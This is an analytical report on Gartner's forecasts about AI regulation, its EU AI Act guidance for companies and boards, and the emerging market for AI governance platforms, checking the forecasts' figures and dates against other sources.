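# Gartner on AI regulation, AI governance platforms and the payoff from responsible AI

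## How Gartner makes predictions, and what it forecast about AI regulation

Gartner is an American research and advisory company based in Stamford, Connecticut. It sells subscriptions that give executives access to its written research and the analysts behind it, and it runs conferences and a consulting business. In 2025 it took in $6.5 billion, $5.1 billion of it from subscriptions, according to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*. It has more than 13,000 client enterprises, and over three quarters of its contract value comes from leaders of information technology (IT) departments and their teams.

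Gartner advises both buyers and sellers of technology. Technology vendors made up a little under a quarter of its contract value in 2024, and the firm helps them decide which AI products to build and what to charge. A forecast of more AI regulation therefore matters commercially to both groups, because it gives buyers a reason to buy compliance software and vendors a reason to make it. Gartner says that no third party influences its research, but clients do affect which subjects it covers. A neural network sorts their searches and questions, and analysts use the resulting priorities to decide what to write about.

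Gartner gives much of its advice as "strategic planning assumptions", its name for predictions with a date and a number, usually of the form "by 2028, X% of organizations will do Y". A manager can put such a figure straight into a budget or a board paper. On the source of the figures, Gartner's *AI’s Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think*, a public article on its predictions for 2026, mentions "observable signals" and the insight of its experts. The public versions of the predictions include no probabilities and no rule for deciding afterwards whether a prediction came true.

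The reasoning may be fuller in Gartner's reports, but only paying clients can read them. Everyone else gets press releases, conference summaries and abstracts. The abstract of *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act, Phase 2* (2024), for instance, consists of a short summary and two key findings, and the second finding breaks off mid-sentence above a prompt to log in. A forecast with no baseline in the press release may therefore have one in the client report, but journalists quote the release. Gartner states at the foot of the same abstract that its publications consist of opinions, which "should not be construed as statements of fact". It also disclaims any warranty that its information is accurate or complete, and says that it does not give legal advice.

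### The spread of AI regulation

Gartner has made at least three forecasts about how far AI regulation will spread. In *AI Regulations to Drive Responsible AI Initiatives*, an interview published in February 2024, Gartner predicted that by 2026 half of the world's governments would enforce responsible AI "through regulations, policies and the need for data privacy". Gartner uses the term "responsible AI" for practices such as transparency, reducing bias, security and privacy. The analyst Anushree Verma expected competing national rules to divide the digital world along national lines and make foreign AI products harder for companies to use.

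Whether that prediction came true depends almost entirely on how strictly one reads the words after "through". Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a survey of 178 countries by a consumer technology site, found in early 2026 that comprehensive AI laws bound 33 of them, or 19%. Of those, 27 were European Union members covered by the EU AI Act. Another 47 countries were working on laws, but even if all of them had finished in time, the total would have been 45%. On a strict reading, Gartner was well off. But "policies and the need for data privacy" is so loose that a government with a data protection law and a published AI strategy might qualify, and on that reading half of governments had quite possibly met the prediction before Gartner made it.

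Gartner (2025) published the next version in October 2025, in its ten top predictions for the coming years. It predicted that by 2027 fragmented AI regulation would cover 50% of the world's economies and drive $5 billion in compliance investment. Its stated reason was that lawmakers had proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in the previous year, no two of which defined AI consistently. This supports the claim that regulation is fragmented, but it is weaker evidence that regulation will cover half the world's economies, because most bills never become law.

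Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*, published four months later on 17 February 2026, gave different numbers. It predicted that fragmented regulation would quadruple by 2030, extend to 75% of the world's economies and drive $1 billion in total compliance spending.

The two spending figures are hard to reconcile, because the $1 billion forecast assumes more regulation over a longer period than the $5 billion one. The $5 billion may include costs that the $1 billion leaves out, but "total" is an odd word for the narrower figure. Gartner also expects spending on AI governance platforms (software for keeping track of an organization's AI systems and their risks) to pass $1 billion by 2030. If both forecasts hold, that software would take up the whole compliance budget, leaving nothing for lawyers, auditors or staff, even though the October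 release predicted "dedicated headcount" as well as software. My best guess is that the $1 billion compliance figure is a mislabeled software forecast, but neither release explains the discrepancy.

"Economies" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a count of countries or a share of world output. SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets, trigger lawsuits* (2025) used the second meaning, reporting the earlier 50% as half of "the global economy". The difference is large because a count of countries gives the United States and Malta equal weight.

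Gartner doesn't define the regulation it predicts will quadruple or give a starting count. Trackers of AI policy count very different things. Simpson, Denney and colleagues' *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* includes national strategies and policies alongside comprehensive laws and laws for single uses. The best-known count of legislation is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. It covers national laws in the G20 group of large economies, and its country totals for 2016 to 2025 add up to 96, with the United States (25) and South Korea (17) highest. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the method. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", and people check the results. Each enacted law counts once, however many AI provisions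 it contains.

Stanford HAI separately counts laws passed by American states, and those add up to 416 over the same decade. Here is what a fourfold rise by the end of 2030 would take on three possible measures:

| What is counted | Starting total | Four times that | Needed per year | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI laws in the G20 | 96 | 384 | about 58 | 11 passed in 2025 |
| AI laws of US states | 416 | 1,664 | about 250 | 150 passed in 2025 |
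| Countries under a comprehensive AI law | 33 of 178 | 132 of 178 | about 20 | 47 countries working on one |

The forecast looks out of reach on the G20 measure but is conceivable on the state measure, given that the states passed fewer than ten such laws in 2020. On the country measure, a fourfold rise would bring the total to 132 of 178 countries, or 74%, which nearly matches the forecast of 75% of economies. Gartner may have arrived at the two numbers this way, or the match may be a coincidence. If this is the right reading, the forecast requires about 134 of those 178 countries to have comprehensive AI laws by the end of 2030, and the countries now drafting laws would supply fewer than half of the additions.

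The target is much closer under a looser standard. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions in July 2026. Four had adopted or proposed comprehensive legislation. Five more had binding AI rules through amendments to older laws or through secondary legislation, with China's the most extensive. Four others, including Singapore, relied only on voluntary schemes. The first two groups make up nine of the 14, or 64%, but the sample leans towards large and wealthy places, and some of the nine had only proposed their laws.

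Events have supported the prediction of fragmented AI regulation more than the prediction of steady growth. Japan and Italy passed national AI laws in 2025. Kazakhstan's took effect in January 2026, and a new Vietnamese law was due to follow in March, according to Comparitech. In the United States, the Senate struck a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill in July 2025, and the states kept legislating. But a White House order that December directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made some federal funding depend on states' restraint in regulating AI. By then, Colorado had postponed key dates in its law on algorithmic discrimination to mid-2026, and Texas had removed most private-sector duties from its own act before passing it, according to Stanford HAI. By July 2026, Cullen International described the United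 States as actively discouraging state-level rules. The EU has also delayed some of the AI Act's heaviest duties.

None of this produced a single American standard. The federal order targeted state laws without replacing them with a comprehensive statute, so companies had to plan for rules that a court might later strike down. Gartner's wording covers this kind of fragmentation well enough. A rising number of laws is a poorer guide to compliance work, because the tally includes Japan's act, which mainly promotes AI research and use, and a Montana law that limits what government may restrict, and each counts as much as the EU AI Act would.

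### Legal disputes at technology companies

On 6 October 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that violations of AI regulation would result in a 30% increase in legal disputes for tech companies by 2028. The release gives no base year or baseline number of disputes. It also does not define "tech companies" or specify whether legal disputes include regulators' inquiries or only lawsuits.

That sentence could mean that AI violations will raise the total number of legal disputes involving tech companies by 30%. That would be a very big change, because these companies already fight over patents, contracts, privacy and employment. It could also mean that only disputes about AI regulation will rise by 30%, which is a weaker claim. Many of the relevant laws were new or not yet in force in 2025, so a 30% rise from a small base over three years would be hard to avoid. Testing the first reading would require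 a fixed list of companies, counts of their disputes in 2025 and 2028, and a way to sort the 2028 disputes by cause. The sorting would be difficult, since a plaintiff can bring claims under an AI law and an older consumer law in the same suit.

The release also contains survey results, which could be mistaken for the evidence behind the forecast. In May and June 2025, Gartner surveyed 360 IT leaders involved in rolling out generative AI tools. Over 70% put regulatory compliance among their top three challenges in deploying AI productivity assistants widely. Only 23% were very confident that their organization could manage security and governance when rolling out generative AI tools. Gartner printed the 23% figure directly under the headline.

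Those numbers measure worry among people installing AI, not violations or lawsuits, and the respondents did not necessarily work at tech companies. Worry could even reduce violations and lawsuits if it makes an organization careful. Gartner supports the forecast itself with an argument from the analyst Lydia Clougherty Jones. She says countries regulate AI differently, which creates inconsistent and often incoherent obligations that may expose companies to liability. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to predict 30% rather than 10% or 100%.

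### "Death by AI" claims

The forecast with the nearest deadline is the one whose number changed. In its release of top predictions, as posted on 21 October 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 1,000 by the end of 2026 because of insufficient guardrails on AI risk. SiliconANGLE reported the same figure that day, and it appeared in the Australian edition from Gartner (2025) a day later. It was still in a conference summary by Gartner (2025) on 17 November.

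By 20 March 2026, the forecast had changed to 2,000 death claims, the figure in a copy of Guhl's *Gartner Reveals Top Strategic AI Predictions for 2026 and Beyond* stored that day. In July 2026, the October release on Gartner's website and the conference summary from Gartner (2025) also gave 2,000. Both were still dated 21 October 2025, with no note of a correction. Gartner had also edited the release to lower the share of monetary transactions it expected to be programmable by 2030 from 22% to 20%.

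Gartner doubled the forecast between mid-November and late March, and a reader who opens the release now would think it had predicted 2,000 all along. Gartner may have had a good reason, such as a run of new lawsuits, but it did not publish one with the revised text. A fair scorer would treat these as two forecasts, one of 1,000 made 14 months before the deadline and one of 2,000 made between nine and 13 months before it.

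Scoring either prediction requires a definition of a "death by AI" claim. The closest Gartner comes to one is a reference to "wrongful death incidents of AI-related safety failures". The examples in SiliconANGLE's report ranged from autonomous vehicle mishaps to flawed medical recommendations. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Onset of 'Death by AI' Claims* included deaths caused by the people implementing the software as well as by the software itself. It's unclear whether claims include demands made to insurers as well as lawsuits, whether several relatives suing over one death make one claim or several, and whether the total covers only 2026 or everything since AI litigation began. It's also unclear whether a suit over a crash involving driver-assistance software would count.

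Gartner has not published a running count of death claims alongside its forecast, and there seems to be no independent one. The closest available measure is the number of recorded AI incidents, fatal or not, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About Governance Gaps*, a summary of the Stanford report. Two thousand death claims would be more than five times the 2025 figure. The forecast could still be right, because one incident can lead to many claims and incident databases miss cases, but a total above 2,000 would have to come largely from unrecorded deaths or from many claims over the same events.

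On 2 April 2026, Gartner (2026) put its forecast of more than 2,000 claims worldwide under the headline of a release urging general counsel, the chief lawyers of companies, to consider insurance written specifically for AI risks. The release's more practical argument is that insurers are adding AI exclusions to their ordinary policies. A general counsel can check this by reading the company's own policy, however many deaths there turn out to be.

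## Gartner's guidance to companies and boards on the EU AI Act and AI risk

Most of Gartner's advice on AI regulation concerns the EU AI Act, which covers companies of any nationality that sell or use AI in the European Union. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. A system is high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as scoring exams, judging loan applications or sorting CVs, or if it is a safety component in a regulated product. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must follow transparency rules, and the Act places almost no requirements on the rest.

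The Act also divides responsibility between "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", which use them. Providers of high-risk systems have more duties. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the system, allow for human oversight and carry out a conformity assessment, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a seller of AI governance services. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs.

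The top fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, applies only to the most serious violations, such as using a banned system. For most other failures by providers and deployers, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, according to Ethisphere, a company that advises on business ethics. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million for using a banned system and up to €60 million for mishandling a high-risk one.

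In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they now stand:

| Rules | Date in the original Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
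| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but some existing generators of synthetic content had until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

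### Cataloging and classifying a company's AI

Gartner published its method for preparing for the EU AI Act in two phases. In *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act, Phase 1*, published in April 2024, Henein and Rigon (2024) advised companies to discover and catalog their AI. Phase 2, published in June, covered assessing the risk of each use and assigning it to a tier. Nader Henein explained the cataloging step in a public Gartner interview, *Organizations Should Evaluate Four AI Deployment Classes* (2024), sorting AI by how a company comes to have it.

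"AI in the wild" means public tools such as ChatGPT that employees use for work, formally or informally. Henein suggests finding these tools through staff education and surveys, backed by the IT team's web traffic data. "Embedded AI" is built into standard software that a company buys, including online subscriptions. The company may not know the AI is there, so it has to ask its suppliers.

"AI in-house" covers models that the company trains itself, and its data scientists should already have the records. "Hybrid AI" combines an off-the-shelf foundation model (a large general model that others can build on) with the company's own data, so cataloging it requires both questioning the supplier and checking internal records. The Act doesn't use these classes. Henein uses them because each needs its own way of reducing risk. For example, a company can retrain its own model but can only press a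 supplier to fix an embedded one.

Suppose a company subscribes to recruitment software with a feature that ranks applicants by their CVs. Its purchasing records may list the product only as recruitment software, so a search for AI projects would miss it. Under Gartner's method, the company classes the feature as embedded AI, asks the supplier how it works and what personal data it processes, and records the answers. It then uses Gartner's decision tree to choose the risk tier. The Commission lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, so the feature goes in the high-risk tier and the company takes on a deployer's duties from 2 December 2027.

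If the same product also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, that feature could fall under the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, so the company needs to catalog features as well as products. UNLEASH's *What CHROs need to know about the EU AI Act* (2025), an article for heads of human resources that carries Gartner's disclaimer, listed employee sentiment analysis as high-risk but did not mention the ban, which took effect two weeks after the article was published.

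Gartner's classes also don't determine who counts as the provider. *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, makes determining the company's role for each system a separate step. That is easy for the recruitment software, where the supplier is the provider. But if a recruiter instead ranks CVs with a general chatbot, which Gartner would class as AI in the wild, the recruiter's company can become the provider under Article 25 of the Act because it is using a general system for a high-risk purpose.

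Gartner's 2024 risk tiers also differ from the Commission's. They were low-risk, general-purpose, high-risk and prohibited, with no tier for the transparency duties that the Commission places under limited risk. A company could therefore classify a customer-service chatbot as low-risk and miss the transparency rules that apply to it. The tier names don't indicate these duties, though the full report may cover them.

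### Why Gartner stresses purchased software

Henein argued that almost every organization has some exposure, since it is responsible for the AI it buys as well as any it builds, and that most of a company's AI goes unnoticed inside everyday platforms. He said many organizations think they aren't affected because they don't build AI. Gartner expected the high-risk rules in Phase 2 to cover many embedded online services and to require a good deal of due diligence and documentation.

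This warning is useful because a company can't oversee an AI feature it doesn't know it has, but it is a weaker guide to the company's legal burden. Henein's own examples of invisible AI are spam and malware filters, and the Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk. When a company buys a high-risk system, the provider still has most of the legal duties.

Gartner's advice later became more selective. In April 2024 Henein wanted companies to list every AI-enabled system. Henein and Rigon (2025) updated the advice that October in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act, Phase 1*. According to a summary by Akeneo, a software vendor that distributes the report, the update dropped the goal of an exhaustive inventory at the start. The goal became finding systems that may meaningfully affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The update also reduced the tiers to three by leaving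 out general-purpose AI.

The update describes several ways to add AI systems to the catalog. Employees submit the tools they use, developers register what they build, and staff check for AI whenever the company updates an application. The company also runs targeted searches in departments with riskier work, such as HR and insurance. For each system, it records the intended use, possible misuse, personal data, supplier and business context.

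The check at each update matters for the recruitment software because a supplier could add CV ranking years after the sale. Starting with HR would also find the software sooner than a company-wide survey would. But the company would then rely on employees to report risky uses in unexpected places. A warehouse manager who asks a chatbot which temporary workers to rehire may not think of it as an AI system. Some vendors sell software that automates parts of the AI inventory.

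### How Gartner's dates held up

Gartner's *EU’s New AI Act Will Disrupt Tech CEOs in Europe and Beyond* (23 May 2024) said enactment was "likely" by October, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The same abstract told sellers to expect bans on unacceptable products within six months, or by late November, but the bans applied from 2 February 2025. In June 2024 Gartner expected the high-risk rules in June 2026, and the law set 2 August 2026. Both predicted dates were about two months early, so a company that planned around them would have been ready in time.

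The 2026 amendments made a much bigger difference. National Law Review reported that they delayed the deadline for AI in employment, education and credit assessment by 16 months. The later date also widens an exemption. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Most suppliers of online software keep changing their products, but a recruitment tool on sale in 2026 may escape the high-risk duties even after the new deadline of December 2027 if its design does not change significantly.

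Some of Gartner's public notes from 2026 were less up to date than others. *EU AI Act Countdown* (Roussel, 23 March 2026) described the Act as "set to take effect in August 2026", although its first bans had already applied for over a year. The abstract also linked the top fine to noncompliance in general, whereas Henein and Rigon's earlier guidance had correctly linked it to banned systems.

On 8 May, Gartner's *GC Should Reassess AI Governance Following the EU’s Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) advised general counsel to use the extended timelines to refocus on high-risk activities. The advice is sensible but came early. The EU did not sign the amendments until 8 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the August deadline remained law until then.

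Most of the practical advice still applies despite the delay. A company still needs a catalog to find banned uses, and the extra time makes it easier to get answers from suppliers before a contract renewal. The advice on training is a partial exception. The UNLEASH article recommended AI literacy programs, and the amendments give the Commission and member states a greater role in promoting literacy, according to the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. People who oversee a high-risk system will still need to understand it.

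The transparency rules were not delayed, and they apply to far more than high-risk systems. Gartner's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Demand Broader Actions Than Expected From GC* (2026) advised general counsel to work with IT, marketing and other departments to update disclosures and notices, and warned that the duties might cover more systems than companies had anticipated. By then, according to the law firm Cobalt, the Commission had published guidelines and its AI Office had developed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

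Gartner published this note on 3 August, the day after the transparency rules began to apply. Counsel who had spent the summer on high-risk systems, as the May note suggested, may have had little ready for them. In the recruitment software, a chatbot that answers applicants' questions would have come under the transparency rules 16 months before the CV ranking came under the high-risk rules.

### What directors told Gartner

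Gartner's *An EU AI Act Readiness Checklist for Legal, Compliance, Risk and Audit* (2025), whose text predates the Act's formal adoption, recommended that legal, risk and audit leaders work with the board to remove banned uses of AI and limit the impact of high-risk ones. It also called for clear owners for each part of the work, so that legal and audit teams don't duplicate tasks or leave gaps.

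Gartner's evidence about boards comes from surveys of non-executive directors, who oversee a company's management without being part of it. Gartner (2024) surveyed 328 of them online between June and August 2024. Eighty percent said their board's practices and structures were inadequate to oversee AI, and 91% saw AI as an opportunity for shareholder value rather than a risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 71% of the directors held both views.

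The 80% figure measures confidence in overseeing AI generally, not in meeting the EU AI Act. Gartner attributed the weakness to most directors' lack of a technology background, and 77% of respondents said they would need to assign more directors with technology expertise within a year. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that boards have followed through. Of the roughly 600 directors of US public companies surveyed, 27% rated specialized expertise, in fields such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in their next board candidate, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

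Directors' appetite for technology risk seems to have grown since 2024. In Gartner's first survey, 58% wanted to take more of it. Gartner (2025) put the figure at 71% among 330 directors surveyed in April and May 2025. Those directors also ranked AI as the investment most likely to raise shareholder value. *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026) put the figure at 64% in a 2026 board survey. Gartner's 2025 release included no new figure on whether boards could oversee AI, so it's unclear whether oversight improved as appetite rose.

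Enthusiasm for technology is also poor evidence of its value, since Gartner's *The Key to Maximizing Shareholder Value in 2025* says that some directors misjudge where that value comes from. Even so, Gartner advised technology and security chiefs to present impacts and risks to the board in financial terms wherever possible.

### Eight questions for the board

Gartner's *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy* is the most concrete of its public advice to directors. It recommends putting the questions to management regularly and asking for numbers with the answers. There are two questions in each of four groups:

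- On strategy and finance, how is AI changing the business and what is the risk of not acting? Do AI models fit the company's strategy and cost structure?
- On performance, how does the company measure results and detect declining accuracy? What safeguards exist against errors, hallucinations and bias?
- On capabilities, does the company have the people, processes and systems to expand its use of AI? Is its data governance mature enough?
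- On law, risk and governance, what ethical principles apply and how does the company respond to departures from them? What risk framework does it use, and which named executives are responsible?

For the framework, Gartner suggests ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. The measures for the legal and risk group include scores for explainability, transparency and fairness, along with feedback from users and stakeholders. Directors should also track the share of AI uses with a risk classification, the maturity of AI security, AI liability insurance coverage, and AI's impact on intellectual property violations, product safety, cybersecurity, privacy and third-party risk.

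Asking for a named executive is probably the most useful part, since a company can easily have a risk program with no one in charge of it. The scores are harder to use because Gartner's public version does not include a method for calculating a fairness score, and a single company-wide number could hide one badly biased recruitment tool among dozens of harmless systems.

Gartner also wants directors to use AI themselves. Its *How General Counsel Can Drive Board AI Adoption* reports that 86% of organizations pilot or deploy AI but only 18% of boards actively use it. It sorts directors into resisters, skeptics, experimenters and advocates, and Gartner says they need to be at least experimenters to oversee AI effectively. Some hands-on experience probably helps, but Gartner offers no public evidence that directors need to reach that level. The scale also makes caution look like immaturity, because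 its "resisters" include directors who consider AI potentially risky.

### Insurance and emerging risks

In April 2026, Gartner urged general counsel to get what it calls "affirmative AI insurance". These policies can cover losses from false output, discrimination claims, copyright claims and physical damage, and some refund costs when a model misses its performance targets. Gartner advises general counsel to find the gaps in their existing insurance first, then assess AI risks with the compliance, IT, security and marketing teams.

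Existing insurance does leave gaps. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American body that drafts standard policies, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance, according to the law firm Fenwick. Technology liability policies may not help a company that buys recruitment software, because insurers design them for the companies that supply AI tools, as Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains. The kinds of cover Gartner lists do not include regulators' fines, so a board shouldn't assume that a policy would pay a penalty under the AI Act.

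Gartner also predicts that by 2030 insurers will require strong risk controls before they sell AI liability cover, "driving a 60% boost in AI security and governance controls". Such a requirement could plausibly lead companies to add controls, and Gartner expects those with good governance to pay lower premiums. The 60% figure is hard to interpret because it could refer to spending, the number of controls or the share of companies that have them.

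By late 2026 Gartner's message on risk had moved further towards business strategy. Gartner (2026) reported two new AI risks in its third-quarter survey of emerging risks. According to Gibson (2026), in *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks*, the 308 respondents were risk managers, auditors and senior executives. They ranked AI's discovery of cyber vulnerabilities first and energy supply shocks second. "AI strategy miscalculation", which includes investing too aggressively or before the company is ready, ranked third. Losing ground to competitors that use AI better ranked fourth, and an unprepared workforce ranked fifth.

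Reducing one of the two new risks can increase the other, since a company that slows down to avoid a bad investment gives its rivals more time. Gartner recommends tying each AI investment to a business outcome and checking readiness and governance before expanding it. In a separate 2026 survey of finance chiefs that Pogorelec cites, only 17% said that more than half of their AI projects had delivered measurable revenue growth or savings.

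Regulation is not among the top five. But the ranking covers emerging risks, and respondents may no longer count a 2024 law as one.

### What the board guidance can miss

Gartner presents compliance to general counsel mainly as a legal duty with fines attached, while Roussel's note presents the same deadline to vendors as a "massive opportunity". Gartner's guidance to boards treats compliance mostly as a financial exposure and a condition of getting value from AI, which probably suits directors who prefer to hear from their finance chief. But this framing encourages them to weigh the cost of compliance against the likely fine, and the company must obey the Act even if breaking it would be cheaper.

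The board questions also pay less attention to the people AI affects than Gartner's 2025 catalog guidance, which selects systems by their effect on people's lives, safety and rights. The questions cover bias and fairness, but mostly as matters of performance and liability. When software wrongly rejects an applicant, the company sees no cost unless that person complains or sues.

None of the eight questions mentions the EU AI Act or asks whether the company uses a banned system. The closest measure is the share of AI uses with a risk classification, which can mislead. A company that has classified 190 of the 200 uses it knows about can report 95% coverage. If its purchased software contains another 100 uses it hasn't discovered, the true figure is 63%, but the board would see the lower figure only if someone looked for those uses.

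## AI governance platforms as a product category

Gartner's main answer to undiscovered AI is a type of software called the AI governance platform. In October 2024 it named these platforms a coming trend, and 20 months later it was ranking the companies that sold them.

### From trend to ranking

Gartner (2024) included AI governance platforms in its top ten strategic technology trends for 2025. It described them as part of AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management), its wider framework for controls on AI. The platforms would create and enforce policies for responsible use, explain how AI systems work and provide transparency.

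Gartner followed with a Market Guide, which describes a market and lists some of its vendors without ranking them, on 4 November 2025. The guide defines AI governance platforms as tools that ensure organizations adhere to policies, regulations and standards across common principles of responsible AI, according to *2025 Gartner® Market Guide to AI Governance Platforms*, a page from Monitaur, a vendor that distributes the guide. Under the guide, a platform must keep an inventory of AI, manage risk and regulatory requirements, enforce policy automatically while systems run, and work with a company's other software.

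In June 2026 Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that ranks vendors by ability to execute and completeness of vision. Its companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), assessed the same 13 vendors on 13 capabilities. By then the platforms were tools to "centrally define, approve and enforce responsible AI policies" across uses of AI, applications and agents (AI programs that act with some independence).

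The 2024 description included explaining how AI systems work, but the 2026 definition does not. Explainability is also absent from the 13 capabilities, which include audit trails, data mapping and tracking the value that AI produces. Products may still offer explanations under another heading, such as risk scoring. But the emphasis has moved from understanding AI systems to controlling their use, and a platform could score well without being able to explain why hiring software ranked a rejected applicant low.

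OneTrust, which was also ranked, reports that IBM placed highest on both axes of the chart and that ServiceNow and Truyo were also among the Leaders. The companion report scored products for four purposes. Holistic AI came first for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5, and Airia came first for security, though neither is a Leader on the chart. Holistic AI quotes Gartner as writing that more than 100 vendors market AI governance capabilities but few products meet the full needs of large companies.

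### What a platform does

The platform starts with an inventory, which Gartner calls foundational. For the recruitment software, the company records the product, the feature that ranks applicants by their CVs, the supplier, the person responsible and whether the feature is in use.

The platform then assesses the feature against a framework. Gartner says platforms must support the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and ISO 42001. The feature is high-risk under the EU AI Act, so the platform can turn the company's duties into tasks, such as naming someone competent to oversee the feature.

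The next function is enforcing policy while the system runs, which Gartner calls "runtime" enforcement. Suppose company policy requires a recruiter to review every rejection. A platform with the right connection to the hiring software could hold each rejection email until a recruiter approved it. Without that connection, it could store the policy but not apply it. If the company bought the software, enforcement therefore depends largely on what the supplier allows.

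The platform also monitors the system for anomalies and misuse. If the share of women on shortlists fell sharply after a software update, an alert could prompt the company to investigate. Finally, the platform keeps evidence for auditors, including who approved the feature, what data it used and how the company responded to the alert.

A product may do some of these jobs well and others badly. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an outside analysis of the market, points out that one product can list AI across a whole company yet control only some of it, while another can reliably block an agent's action with little information about the business rule behind it. Frontier also warns that frameworks such as NIST's guide how a company manages AI but don't establish that any product enforces the rules. A vendor that claims to "support" the EU AI Act might offer little more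 than a questionnaire based on it.

Gartner (2026) predicted in March that by 2030 half of AI agent deployment failures would result from governance platforms' insufficient runtime enforcement and insufficient interoperability between systems. This would be hard to test, because when an agent makes a bad purchase, an investigator could blame the model, the instructions or the agent's permissions instead of the missing control that might have stopped it, which is the cause Gartner's prediction would count.

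### Why existing compliance software may not be enough

Companies already had governance, risk management and compliance (GRC) software to record risks, assign controls and prepare for audits. Lauren Kornutick, whose byline comes first on both the Market Guide and the Magic Quadrant, argued in February 2026 that these tools can't handle real-time automated decisions or the threat of bias and misuse. An audit checks compliance at one moment, while AI systems and the rules for them keep changing. The Magic Quadrant, as quoted by Airia, called traditional approaches "too slow, static and fragmented".

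That argument is strongest for agents that act thousands of times a day. It is weaker for a CV-ranking feature that changes twice a year, which might need only an ordinary risk record and a bias test after each update.

It is also hard to reconcile with another Gartner forecast, that large enterprises will run an average of ten GRC products by 2028, up from eight in 2025. Jana (2025), in *Credo AI Recognized in the Gartner® Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms*, gives the threshold for a large enterprise as $1 billion in revenue and treats the forecast as a reason to buy a layer that unifies the other products. Gartner doesn't explain in its public text whether AI governance platforms are among the two extra products. If they are, for many companies software sold as central oversight will be another system with its own list of risks.

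AI governance platforms also overlap with GRC software. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* reports that Gartner credited its top-ranked platform with integrated GRC capabilities. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) expected major vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms, because these platforms often build on systems that companies already have. Upgrading an existing GRC product may therefore be an alternative to buying a new platform. Kornutick suggested that companies consider whether business intelligence software could monitor their AI risks instead.

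Gartner acknowledges that buying early carries risks. It expects vendors to merge or buy each other as customers' requirements become clearer. That could give startups financial stability and broaden their products, but it could also stifle innovation and leave customers with software that no longer suits them. Startups may offer more targeted tools, but a new owner can discontinue them. For example, a company that uses a startup's platform to control rejection emails from its recruitment software would lose that control if the new owner dropped the connection between the two. The company would be wise to check before signing that it could export its inventory and audit records.

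Makers of AI systems also threaten the market for separate governance platforms. Holistic AI cites a Gartner prediction that 75% of AI platforms will include governance and responsible AI capabilities by 2027. If that happens, many companies will get some of these functions with the AI they buy, and a separate platform will be worth paying for mainly if it covers AI from several suppliers.

### How big the market is

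In February 2026, Gartner expected spending on AI governance to reach $492 million that year and pass $1 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 19% a year. In August, it forecast $275 million for AI governance platforms in 2026 and $462 million in 2027. The August figure for 2026 is 44% lower than February's, but the growth forecast for 2027 is much faster, at 68%. The market would still reach $1 billion in 2030 if it grew about 29% a year after 2027.

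Gartner may have cut its estimate, or the two forecasts may measure different things. IT-Online, which reprinted the February release, described the $492 million as spending on "AI data governance". The AI news site Creati.ai used the same phrase in its article on the release, *AI Governance Platforms Market Set to Exceed $1 Billion by 2030* (2026). The version on Gartner's website omits the word "data".

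Gartner has a separate forecast for AI data governance, which Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports as rising from $14.8 million in 2024 to $1.89 billion in 2029. A value of $492 million in 2026 would fit between those figures, so Gartner may have put a data governance number under a headline about platforms. However, "surpass $1 billion by 2030" would be an oddly modest way to describe a market forecast to reach $1.89 billion in 2029.

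The February release's other $1 billion figure, for total compliance spending, may be a mislabeled software forecast. According to Monitaur and Jana, the figure had already appeared in the November 2025 Market Guide to AI governance platforms, which strengthens that suspicion. Even as a cumulative sum, it would be too low for total compliance spending, because on the February forecast's growth path, spending on AI governance alone would add up to more than $1 billion by the end of 2027.

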